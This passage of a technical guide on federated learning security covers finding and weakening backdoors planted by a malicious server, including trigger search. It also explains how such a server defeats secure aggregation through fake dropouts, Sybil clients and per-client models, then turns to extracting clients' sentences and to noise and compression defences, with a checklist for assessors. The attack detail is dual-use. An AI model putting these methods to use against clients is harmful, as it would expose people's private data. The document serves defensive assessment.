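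Clients can also weaken a backdoor without knowing the trigger, by training the final model on their own clean data before using it. For the medical assistant, the success rate fell as follows:

| Extra training steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 95% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

Each step used five question-and-answer pairs. The attacker hadn't tried to make the backdoor last, and one who did might do better. A few steps of training are clearly not enough, and a client has to repeat the training whenever the server sends a new model.

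Searching for the trigger is the hardest test. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary records, so testing more of them doesn't help unless some happen to contain the trigger. If the client knew that the trigger was a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture, a computer could try all 460,800 combinations of 900 positions and 512 patterns. In full colour, each position would have about 10⁶⁵ patterns, which is too many to try. A search doesn't always need to find the exact patch, because similar ones may also work, but it must look for the right kind of trigger.

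That is a serious limitation, because a trigger need not be a patch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label certain cars, such as those with a racing stripe, as birds. The attack works on unedited pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also note that Neural Cleanse, a well-known tool for finding backdoors, works only for pixel patterns in classifiers with few classes, and that attackers who know about such tools can evade them. If a tool finds nothing, the client has ruled out only the types of trigger that the tool could have found.

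When a search finds a candidate trigger, the client should also try it on a model it knows to be clean. In one of the 2023 tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, a clean model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 42% of the texts with the trigger, because there were only two possible answers and the added word caused the model to make errors. A success rate of 50% would be weak evidence of a backdoor in that test, but strong evidence on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, where the clean rate was about 1–2%.

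An assessor can test these checks by acting as a malicious server on a test copy of the system. The assessor plants several harmless backdoors with different kinds of trigger, adds a biased gradient and a skewed set of weights, and records which changes the clients' normal checks detect and after how many rounds. The people who run the checks shouldn't know the triggers, or the test will be far easier than the real task.

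## Hiding single updates with secure aggregation

Most of the attacks on client data described so far start from one client's update, which secure aggregation hides in a sum. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues introduced the best-known protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). They designed it for phones that may disconnect at any moment, and proved that it hides single updates even from a malicious server. But the proof covers only the addition, and Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) that a malicious server also influences the updates being added.

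### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask: 4 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 5 + 4 + (−2) = 7
- B sends 7 − 4 + 6 = 9
- C sends 9 − (−2) − 6 = 5

The server receives 7, 9 and 5, which add up to 21, the same total as 5 + 7 + 9. (It is a coincidence that the masked values are the same three numbers in a different order.) In general, client i sends

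yᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ mᵢⱼ − Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ mⱼᵢ (mod M)

where xᵢ is its update and mᵢⱼ is the mask it shares with client j. "Mod M" means that numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach M, like hours on a clock. If masks were always small, a masked value of 7 would suggest an update near 7. The protocol therefore turns updates into whole numbers and picks each mask evenly from the full range from 0 to M − 1, so that every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), a version for hospital recordings of brain activity, sets M to 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

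An update can contain millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. Two clients can avoid exchanging long lists of masks by agreeing on a short secret and using it to generate the same list of random-looking numbers. They can agree on the secret through the server without revealing it. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Client A picks a private key of 3 and publishes the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10, as its public key. Client B picks 4 and publishes the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4. A then computes the remainder of 4³ and B that of 10⁴, and both get 18, the shared secret. The server has seen only the public keys, 10 and 4. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared secret from the public keys.

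A malicious server could still replace A's public key with its own and pose as A. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) explains that such protocols must assume either that the server behaves honestly while clients exchange keys, or that clients can look up each other's keys in a trusted directory, called a public key infrastructure (PKI).

### When a client drops out

If C disconnects before sending its masked update, the server has 7 from A and 9 from B. These add up to 16, but A's and B's updates add up to 12. The extra 4 comes from the masks they share with C, −2 and 6, which C's masked update would have cancelled.

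To prepare for this, every client splits its private key into shares and gives them to the other clients. Anyone with enough shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If two shares are enough, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share a different point on that line. Two points determine the line, but a line through only one known point could cross the axis at any height. When C drops out, the server collects shares of its key from the remaining clients, rebuilds the key, works out the masks and subtracts them (16 − 4 = 12).

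*FederBoost* (2020) points out that a malicious server could exploit this recovery step by falsely claiming that C had dropped out. The server would get C's masks, apply them to the 5 that C sent, and obtain 5 + (−2) + 6 = 9, which is C's update. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the same problem can arise without a lie if C's message is only late.

Each client therefore adds a second mask and also shares the secret behind it. If C's second mask is 10, C sends 15 instead of 5, and the false claim gives the server only 19, which still includes the second mask. The server may request shares of either a client's private key or its second mask, and honest clients never reveal both for the same client.

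The server could try to collect both kinds of share by telling half of the clients that C had dropped out and the other half that it hadn't. The protocol prevents this by requiring a large number of shares to rebuild each secret. If the server secretly controls m of the n clients, and these hand over everything, it can't obtain both secrets as long as each takes more than (n + m)/2 shares to rebuild. With 100 clients, 33 of them controlled by the server, the requirement is 67 shares, but the round then fails if more than 33 clients drop out. This agrees with the limit that Pasquini and colleagues give for the 2017 protocol, which tolerates control of just under a third of the clients.

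Recovery is also slow. *LightSecAgg* identifies it as the main bottleneck, because the work can grow with the square of the number of clients. If 100 of 1,000 phones drop out, the server has to regenerate 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks, each as long as the update. Later versions reduce this work by having each client share masks with only some of the others. *FederBoost* leaves recovery out because it assumes its clients, large organisations, will stay connected. Hospitals could also leave it out, but then a single crashed computer would make the round fail.

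### One message per client

Clients in the 2017 protocol also have to wait for each other. Bell-Clark and colleagues calculate that if phones check in at 10 per second, gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and the first phones may have left by then. In their protocol, Willow, each client sends one message and can then disconnect.

In a simplified example, clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. They pick random keys of 30, 12 and 8 and add them to their updates to get 35, 19 and 17. Each client sends the server its masked update and its key, encrypted so that only a committee of other parties can decrypt it. The encryption lets the server add up the keys without seeing them. The masked updates add up to 71. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys, 50, and the server subtracts it from 71 to get 21, the sum of the updates.

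Clients don't need to know who else is taking part, so only the committee needs a public key infrastructure (PKI). The committee handles keys rather than updates, so its work doesn't grow with the size of the model. For an update of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads less than 500 kilobytes.

Willow shifts trust from the other clients to the committee. More than half of its members must be honest, because a server that controlled the majority could decrypt one client's key. Protection against a malicious server also requires verifiers, who check that no client is counted more than once. Without them, the server could add one client's message a thousand times, making it dominate the sum.

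*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh et al., 2026) makes this check much more efficient. It supports 8 million clients, and verification takes less than a second. It also closes a gap in Willow's security proof, which had not ruled out attacks that use messages derived from another client's encrypted message. An assessor should therefore ask which version a system runs.

Google announced a one-message system in May 2026. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe how small committees of phones help to unlock a noisy total, while protected hardware on the server provides a second layer of security. The system measures how well Android's on-device safety features work. It doesn't train a model, so it is not evidence that Google's federated learning has the same protection. Gascón and Raykova say that phones serve on committees infrequently and when they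 are available, but they don't explain how the system keeps Google from filling a committee with its own phones.

### What an honest sum reveals

Pasquini and colleagues describe two benefits that people expect from adding many clients' updates together: the sum should blur individual records, and any detail that survives shouldn't be traceable to a particular client. Neither benefit is guaranteed, even if the server follows the protocol.

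Under FedSGD, the sum of several clients' gradients is the same as the gradient of one large batch, apart from any weighting. If 20 clients each train on one record, the server receives the gradient of a batch of 20, and SPEAR has rebuilt batches of that size exactly on fully connected networks. The protection therefore depends on the total number of records in the sum as well as the number of clients. Rounding the updates to whole numbers may disrupt exact attacks of this kind, so an assessor should test attacks on the rounded sum that the server receives.

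Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, studied a server that knows two updates a client might have sent and tries to work out which one the client sent from the sum of all clients' updates in one round. They found that secure aggregation gives weak privacy against this attack, because adding other clients' updates does little to hide an update with many numbers.

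A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose N clients send updates of D numbers each, and all the numbers are independent with the same spread. The distance between the two possible updates, measured against the noise from the other clients, is about

√(2D / (N − 1))

With a million parameters (D) and 1,000 clients (N), this ratio is 45, so the server would almost always choose correctly. If the two updates differ only in whether one record was present, and each client averages over B records, the ratio is about √(D / (N · B)). With the same number of parameters and 100 clients holding 100 records each, it is still 10.

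Real updates are correlated, which makes the test harder. The server also has to know both candidates in advance, and choosing between them is far easier than recovering unknown data. The result is strong evidence that summing updates doesn't provide the worst-case guarantee of differential privacy, but weaker evidence of how much privacy a typical client would lose.

Average leakage falls as more clients join. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) finds this using mutual information, which measures how much the sum reduces uncertainty about a client's data. But some clients can still be exposed when the average is low. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) gives an example in which two possible updates from one client remain distinguishable after three others are added. If only one person in a group types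 a rare word, for example, the entries for that word in the sum come from that person alone. Adding noise to the sum can protect such a client, but enlarging the group might not.

### Small and changing groups

If the server's operator also runs one of two clients, it can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other client's update. *Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019) gives another example, where a server that knows there are exactly two clients works out both of their gradients from two combined ones. Secure aggregation assumes that enough independent clients contribute. The countermeasure is a minimum group size, which should be based on the updates that arrive, not the invitations sent. In the 2017 protocol, the number of shares needed for recovery also sets a minimum, provided the clients' software fixes that number.

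Even large groups can leak a single client's update if their membership changes. If a group's updates sum to 21 with A's included and 16 without it, A's update is 5. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the same attack for any service whose operator can run a calculation with and without one person's data.

The server can isolate a client's update whenever some combination of the sums cancels out everyone else's, even if no two groups differ by just one client. For example, suppose the server gets sums of 12 for A and B, 14 for A and C, and 16 for B and C. It can compute (12 + 14 − 16) / 2 = 5, which is A's update.

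The trick is exact only if each client sends the same update every time. In honest training, updates change because the model does, but a malicious server can keep sending the same model. Pasquini and colleagues note that the 2021 attack that separates sums over many rounds relies on the server doing this and on clients reusing the same data.

A server may not need a client's whole update to detect membership. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) recovers only a few features of each client's update, chosen because they help with detection. This gave more accurate results than first separating the complete updates.

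These attacks exploit the assumption that each sum can be considered separately from the others. One countermeasure is to keep clients in fixed groups, so that A's update never appears without B's and C's. Another is to prevent the server from choosing the clients, which is the aim of *Lotto* (2024), a protocol for selecting participants when the server may be malicious.

### Fake clients

A malicious server can also fill a group with fake clients, called Sybils. If two fake clients send 3 and 8 and the total is 16, the remaining client must have sent 5. A minimum group size doesn't help, because the server can create as many fake clients as it needs. The attack works because secure aggregation assumes that the other clients are real and independent of the server.

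Sources disagree about whether existing protocols prevent Sybil attacks. Pasquini and colleagues write that a PKI is enough to rule out simple ones, while Eichner and colleagues say that secure aggregation offers no protection against them. The answer probably depends on who issues the identities. Twenty hospitals can check each other's keys in person, which makes it hard to add a fake hospital. For phones, the company that runs the server may also run the directory, which would let it register any number of fake phones. Willow does not address this problem, since it allows an attacker to control all clients but one and does not require verified identities.

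The countermeasure to fake clients is to have someone other than the server's operator check each client's identity. If that isn't possible, each client has to add enough noise to its update to protect itself even if all the other clients are fake, or get proof that the server's hardware will add the noise.

### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues introduced an attack in which the server sends every client except the target a model whose gradients are zero. If A is the target and its update is 5, the sum is 5 + 0 + 0 = 5, so the server learns A's update. The attack needs no fake participants or second round. It works for any number of clients and even against a perfect secure-aggregation protocol, because the protocol adds up exactly what the clients give it.

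In networks with ReLU, the server can make a neuron inactive for every record by setting its weights to 0 and its bias to −1. In a plain network, one inactive layer at the start stops the gradients in the later layers, as long as their biases aren't positive. Only the biases of the last layer still get a gradient, and these are about 1,000 of the 25 million parameters in ResNet-50, a common image network. Under FedAvg, the other clients return their inactive models essentially unchanged, so the server can subtract them from the sum.

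The target notices nothing, but the other clients can see that their gradients are zero. If they refuse to send these gradients, too few clients remain for the server to remove the masks, and the target's update stays hidden.

A second attack is harder to spot. The server builds a detector for one record into the target's model, so that two chosen parameters get a gradient only if the record is in the batch. It sets the same two parameters to zero in everyone else's model, then reads the answer from those two entries in the sum. The rest of the training looks normal. In tests on ResNet-20, a small image network, the detector always fired when the record was present. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 and at least 96% in every setting tested. If those figures give equal weight to batches with and without the record, 96% accuracy means a false alarm in about 8% of batches without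 it, often because the batch contains a similar picture. The attack would then be poor for screening many people, but still accurate enough to seriously threaten one person.

Both attacks break the assumption that all clients train the same model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest two countermeasures:

- Clients sign a fingerprint of the model they received and compare it with the others' before sending their updates. Phones can communicate only through the server, so without signatures the server could swap the fingerprints. This can take an extra round of messages.
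- Clients generate their masks from both the shared secret and the received model. If A and B have different models, A might add 4 while B subtracts 11, and the total becomes useless. This needs no extra messages.

Both methods need a PKI, and neither stops a server from sending the same malicious model to everyone. They also don't suit systems that deliberately combine updates from older and newer models.

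In *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the server sends clients different models to recover data from many of them at once. It adds extra layers and gives each client its own filters, so that each client's data affects a separate part of the gradient. It is as if the three clients sent (5, 0, 0), (0, 7, 0) and (0, 0, 9). The sum, (5, 7, 9), reveals each client's value and which client sent it. Within each client's part, the server uses thresholds to separate records, as in the 2022 attack by Fowl and colleagues.

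In one round of FedAvg with 100 clients, each training on 64 small photographs, the attack recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 photographs. Earlier attacks recovered less than 1%. Checking that every client received the same model would stop the attack. Ordinary software might also stop it, because the attack changes the model's architecture. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that when a client loads parameters for layers its own model doesn't have, common machine-learning libraries either report an error or ignore those parameters. This doesn't protect a client that downloads the architecture from the server along with the parameters.

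### Sentences recovered by another client

In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues reported in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* that they had recovered up to 80.2% of clients' sentences word for word from a combined update. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious client, not the server. The attacker sees the shared model before and after a round, knows the learning rate and the number of clients, and has its own gradient.

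A client that knows the average gradient and the number of clients can use its own gradient to work out the average of all the others. For example, if clients A, B and C have gradients of 5, 7 and 9, the average is 7. Client A multiplies it by 3 and subtracts its own 5, which leaves 16 for B and C together, an average of 8. Secure aggregation can't prevent this because the new model reveals the total. A server that sees the total directly could presumably run the same attack.

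The attacker then recovers the sentences in four steps:

1. It reads from the gradient of the input embeddings which tokens the clients used. This is harder in models that use the same embeddings for input and output.
2. It builds candidate sentences one token at a time, guided by the gradient of the output layer and by how natural the text sounds to the model.
3. It computes each candidate's gradient and accepts the sentence only if this appears in the total with about the same strength at three or more different tokens, including one near the end.
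4. It subtracts the accepted sentences from the total and repeats the process, because weaker traces are now easier to see.

In one test with 128 film-review sentences from four clients, the first pass found 51 sentences and the later ones another 49. The table shows the share of sentences that the attack recovered exactly from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with up to 16 tokens per sentence:

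| Sentences in the sum | Film reviews | E-mails | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| 512 | 8% | 9% | 15% |

The 80.2% figure is for sums with up to four times as many tokens as there are values in each token's representation. *DAGER* no longer works on sums of this size. The study's e-mail result is higher than 80.2%. The attack is much weaker on larger sums and recovers almost nothing from the largest ones tested, which combined updates from up to 32 clients.

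Shrikanth and colleagues claim that every sentence the attack accepts is correct. This held for the film reviews, but only two thirds of the sentences accepted from e-mails cut at 96 tokens were correct. The full attack also needs a particular type of transformer. On GPT-2, which is built differently, a reduced version got 38 of its 57 accepted sentences right and found nothing in the largest sums tried.

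Every level of noise tested reduced exact recovery to zero, while limiting the size of the gradients had no effect on recovery. The attack also failed when the server used Adam, a method that rescales each entry of the total, though a modified attack might still work. The number of local steps didn't affect the results, which is surprising because local training normally changes the gradients. The clients' models may have barely changed in those tests.

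The attack recovered names, addresses and phone numbers from the e-mails. It doesn't reveal which client a sentence came from, but the server could often work that out from the text.

### Checklist for a deployment

An operator's statement that it uses secure aggregation leaves most of the important details open. An assessor can check them as follows:

1. Find out whether the system runs the version for honest-but-curious servers or the one for malicious servers. The first assumes that the server passes on clients' keys honestly.
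2. Look in the client's software for the minimum number of updates in a sum. If the server sets this number, a malicious server can lower it.
3. Count the records in the smallest permitted sum, then run the reconstruction and membership tests on that sum as if it came from one client.
4. Ask who verifies clients' identities and whether the operator could register clients of its own. If it could, assume that the server can isolate any client.
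5. Write down who took part in each round as a row of ones and zeros. If some combination of the rows leaves a single client, the server may be able to separate that client's update.
6. On a test copy, send one client a slightly different model. The round should fail, or the sum should come out as random numbers.
7. Send a model with an extra layer and check that the client's software rejects or ignores it.
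8. Falsely report that a client has dropped out, then request both kinds of share for it. The other clients should refuse to provide both.
9. If the system uses a committee, find out who chooses its members, whether the operator could control half of them, and whether anyone checks that each client counts only once.
10. Record everything the client sends. Training losses, record counts or batch statistics that travel outside the encrypted sum still reveal something about a single client.
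11. Ask how much noise the sum contains, who adds it, and whether it would still protect a client if all the others were fake.

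## Limiting leakage with noise and compressed updates

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum can still expose a sentence from the training data or show that a particular record was in it. Random noise can limit what an attacker learns from any attack, including those not yet invented, but it protects clients from the server only if it is added before the server sees the updates. Compressing updates has less overhead and stops many known attacks, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what an attacker can learn.

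### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as training with noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, every output is almost equally likely with and without the record, so the output reveals little about the record. Suppose δ is zero and some output has a 10% probability without the record. With the record, the probability is at most about 11% if ε is 0.1 and about 27% if ε is 1.

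The δ term allows for rare failures, and it must be very small. A procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) therefore gives 1/n as the upper limit for a meaningful δ.

### Clipping and Gaussian noise

DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, first shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C:

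clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum.

For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5. If C is 1, clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 5, each entry of the sum gets noise with a standard deviation of 5, while removing this record would change the sum by a vector of length 1. Without clipping, a single gradient could be long enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

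A malicious server can alter the model so that one record dominates the gradient, but it can't make that record's clipped gradient longer than C. The guarantee therefore holds against all the altered models described earlier if the client clips the gradients and adds the noise itself. The client's software also has to fix C and σ, because a server that controls these settings could set the noise to zero.

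### Adding up the rounds

Every round that uses a record reveals a little more about it. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a measure called zCDP that makes the total easy to calculate. It describes the privacy loss by one number, ρ, and requires that

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρ · α for every α > 1

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If one record can change a result by at most Δ, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s gives

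ρ = Δ² / (2s²)

The values of ρ for separate rounds simply add up, and the total converts to ε as follows:

ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

If the noise is ten times the clipping limit, each round adds 0.005 to ρ. With δ = 0.00001, one round gives ε = 0.48. After 100 rounds, ρ is 100 times as large, at 0.5, but ε is only about 11 times as large, at 5.3.

Operators can often report a lower ε if each step uses only a random fraction q of the records. According to Hayes and colleagues, T steps then give ε ≈ q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ. But this lower ε assumes the attacker doesn't know who took part in which step. A server that picks the clients does know, so the operator can't count random selection of clients as protection against the server. The lower ε can still apply if each client draws records from its own data at random and in secret.

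### One record or one client

Differential privacy is defined by comparing datasets that differ in one record, but the operator decides what counts as a record. A hospital might clip each patient's gradient to protect individual patients, while a phone can clip its whole update to protect everything on the phone.

Bun and Steinke show that if a system guarantees ρ for one record, it guarantees k²ρ for a group of k records. For a patient with ten scans, a ρ of 0.005 per scan becomes 0.5, and ε rises from 0.48 to 5.3. At the same ρ per message, a phone with 1,000 messages has a total ρ of 5,000, which gives its owner no meaningful protection.

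For phones, an assessor should therefore ask for a guarantee that covers the whole client. For hospitals, whose participation is usually known, it makes more sense to protect all of each patient's records. With only 20 hospitals, enough noise to hide a whole hospital would probably also hide most of what the model could learn from that hospital's data.

### Who adds the noise

An operator can truthfully say that a model was trained with differential privacy even if the server saw every update without noise. With central noise, the server adds up the updates and then adds noise once. This protects clients from people who obtain the finished model, but clients must trust the server to add the noise and delete the individual updates.

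With local noise, each client adds enough noise to its update to protect itself before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust the server or the other clients. With distributed noise, each client adds only a small share, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, which includes every client's share of the noise.

Suppose n clients clip their updates to length 1, and the system needs noise with a standard deviation of 5. For one round, this gives an ε of about 1. Central noise leaves an error of 5/n in each entry of the average update. With local noise, n independent errors partly cancel, so the sum has an error of 5√n and the average an error of 5/√n. With distributed noise, each client adds 5/√n. The sum then has an error of 5 and the average an error of 5/n, the same as with central noise. For 1,000 clients, the figures are:

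| Type of noise | Noise in each update | Error in the average | What the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 0.005 | The server |
| Local | 5 | 0.158 | Only its own software |
| Distributed | 0.158 | 0.005 | Secure aggregation and the other clients |

Local noise leaves 32 times as much error as central noise, and reducing the error to 0.005 would take a million clients. With 20 hospitals, local noise leaves only 4.5 times as much error as central noise. It is therefore more practical for a few hospitals that each protect single patients than for thousands of phones that each protect a whole client.

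Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how to add distributed noise in practice. Secure aggregation sums whole numbers, so each client clips its update, randomly rounds each entry up or down to a whole number and adds whole-number noise. An entry of 42.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 43 and a 70% chance of becoming 42, so the rounded value is correct on average. In their tests, using 16 bits or fewer per entry gave results that nearly matched those of central noise.

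The privacy guarantee depends only on noise from honest clients, because a fake client can leave out its noise. If the server fakes 999 of the 1,000 clients, only its own noise of 0.158 protects the remaining client, and ε for the round rises from about 1 to about 50. Clients can guard against this by adding more noise, based on the smallest number of honest clients they expect.

Distributed noise helps against a server that sends every client but one a model that produces zero gradients. The other clients' updates then contain only noise, which still hides the targeted client's update.

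### Limits on membership tests

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) describes membership inference as the attack that most closely tracks the negation of differential privacy. Let S be the set of outputs for which a test answers "member". The definition then becomes a limit on the test:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With δ near zero and a false positive rate of 1%, an ε of 1 limits the true positive rate to 2.7%. At the same ε, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would find at most three of the 1,000 patients in the earlier clinic example. With an ε of 8 and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit.

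That doesn't mean that noise with ε = 8 is useless. The pair (ε, δ) is only a summary of the protection, and Gaussian noise usually protects better than the pair suggests. If a record takes part in every round, the best possible test has a true positive rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + √(2ρ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If the conversion from ρ gives ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001, then ρ is about 1.05. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. An assessor should therefore ask for the noise settings or ρ as well as ε.

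*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) measures risk using the full curve of true and false positive rates instead of a single ε. This allowed about 20% less noise for the same risk, which raised the accuracy of one text classifier from 52% to 70%.

### Limits on reconstruction

A membership test has only two possible answers, while a reconstruction attack has to find one record among many possibilities. Hayes and colleagues use κ for the chance of guessing the record without seeing any training results. If δ is zero, seeing them raises this chance to at most κ · e^ε. At ε = 8, an attacker therefore has at most a 0.3% chance of recovering a secret with a million equally likely values, but the same formula gives no limit for a membership test with a 1% false positive rate.

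Kulynych and colleagues show that the same curve limits membership tests, attribute inference and reconstruction. With Gaussian noise, κ takes the place of the false positive rate in the formula above. The table gives the highest possible success rates when δ is 0.00001 and the record takes part in every round:

| Chance of guessing without training results | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
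| 1 in 10 | 14% | 57% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 19% | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 14% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

A privacy budget too weak to stop membership tests can therefore still stop reconstruction, provided the attacker knows little beforehand. A server that has already narrowed a patient's record down to ten candidates can pick the right one 57% of the time at ε = 8.

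An attack's gain over guessing can also be misleading. Kulynych and colleagues analysed the 2020 US census data, released with ε = 10.6, and found that an attacker's chance of success could rise by 52 percentage points in the worst case. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the gain at less than 0.001 points. But guessing that a person doesn't have the disease is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attack could gain more than 0.01 points, and a small gain is poor evidence that the few people with the disease are safe. If the secret were a four-digit number, Gaussian noise with the same worst case would let an attacker guess it correctly about 1% of the time, which is 100 times as often as by chance.

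Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that comes close to their limit. It takes a shortlist of candidate records, computes each one's gradient and picks the record whose gradient best matches the noisy updates. On CIFAR-10, an attack without a shortlist began to work well only at an ε between 1,000 and 10,000, so anyone who tested only that attack would have greatly underestimated the risk at an ε of 10 or 100.

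They found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk, either. With ten candidates and ε fixed at 4, the highest possible success rate was about 20% when each step used 1% of the records and about 35% when it used 99%.

For pictures, a limit on exact matches may miss the harm of a partial likeness. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, instead calculate the smallest average error any attack could achieve. They compare it with the error of guessing the average picture, which is the best guess without training results. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, every attack at ε = 16 must have at least 51% of that error. At ε = 8, the minimum was 68–75% on four collections of pictures.

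An error of 51% would be about 6 decibels better than the average face, which could be enough to reveal some features. The result is good evidence that a server couldn't rebuild most pictures precisely, but it holds only on average, so an attacker might rebuild some people's faces much more accurately.

### What the noise costs

Bourne and Allison cite a common scale on which an ε of up to 1 gives strong privacy, up to 10 reasonable privacy and above 10 weak privacy. They note that the case for values above 1 rests on common practice and the results of known attacks, not on a guarantee. People use these values because they make models more accurate. When Hayes and colleagues trained the last layer of a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 62% at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 94% without noise. Bourne and Allison's model for CelebA was 96% accurate at ε = 16, one point less than without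 noise.

In these tests, a single party held all the data and added the noise once. Accuracy can fall much further when clients have to protect themselves from the server. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that add noise before the server combines the updates, with ε = 4. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, accuracy was 70% for ordinary FedAvg, 29% for FedAvg with noise, and 51% and 52% for the other two methods. With 100 clients, the figures were 76% without noise and 32%, 52% and 54% with it. These small networks started from random parameters, and a pre-trained model would probably lose less accuracy.

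### Quantising and pruning

Many operators would rather avoid such losses. Compressing updates can also make reconstruction harder, with less loss. Quantising rounds each entry of an update to one of a few values. Pruning, also called sparsification, keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

The record x₁ = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) from the earlier sections has weight gradient (−0.1, −0.45, −0.2) and bias gradient −0.5, so the server can recover the record by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. If the client rounds every entry to the nearest quarter, the server receives (0, −0.5, −0.25) and −0.5, and the division gives (0, 1, 0.5). Every value is wrong, but the result still roughly resembles the record. If the client instead sends only the two entries largest in magnitude out of the four, the division gives (0, 0.9, 0), where the second value is still exactly right.

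Du and colleagues tested such measures against three passive attacks, including one designed to overcome them, with 100 clients training ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Most measures stopped the attacks. Quantising worked best. With 2 bits per entry, which allows only four values, it stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 while accuracy fell by no more than 5%. Clipping alone had almost no effect, probably because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction, and many attacks compare only directions.

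Du and colleagues conclude that even simple processing is an easy defence that preserves accuracy. The evidence for quantising is fairly strong, at least for these attacks. For the other measures the claim is overstated, because they counted an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable.

They also suggest more local steps, or adding public samples to the client's data. More steps can backfire when the client repeats the same records, as shown earlier. Public samples make the batch larger, but a server that can identify them could compute their gradients and subtract those gradients from a one-step update. Changing the pictures before training, for example with random crops, doesn't stop ARES from rebuilding the changed versions.

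### Stronger attacks

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested several defences against older and newer attacks. The table shows their results on chest X-rays for the 2020 search and for CI-Net, a generative attack that can handle large batches. The scores are SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Defence | Model accuracy | 2020 search | CI-Net |
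|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Pruning | 86.1% | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 85.2% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.0% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Soteria (masks part of the last layer's gradient) | 89.0% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gradient dropout | 86.2% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Soteria appears to work very well against the 2020 search but does nothing against CI-Net. Pruning did even worse on CIFAR-10 than on X-rays. Removing 90% of the entries cut the search's score from 0.47 to 0.04, but CI-Net still scored 0.85. The networks used sigmoid activations, which make these attacks easier, so the scores may overstate how well the attacks work on ordinary networks, but they still show that a defence can stop one attack and fail completely against another.

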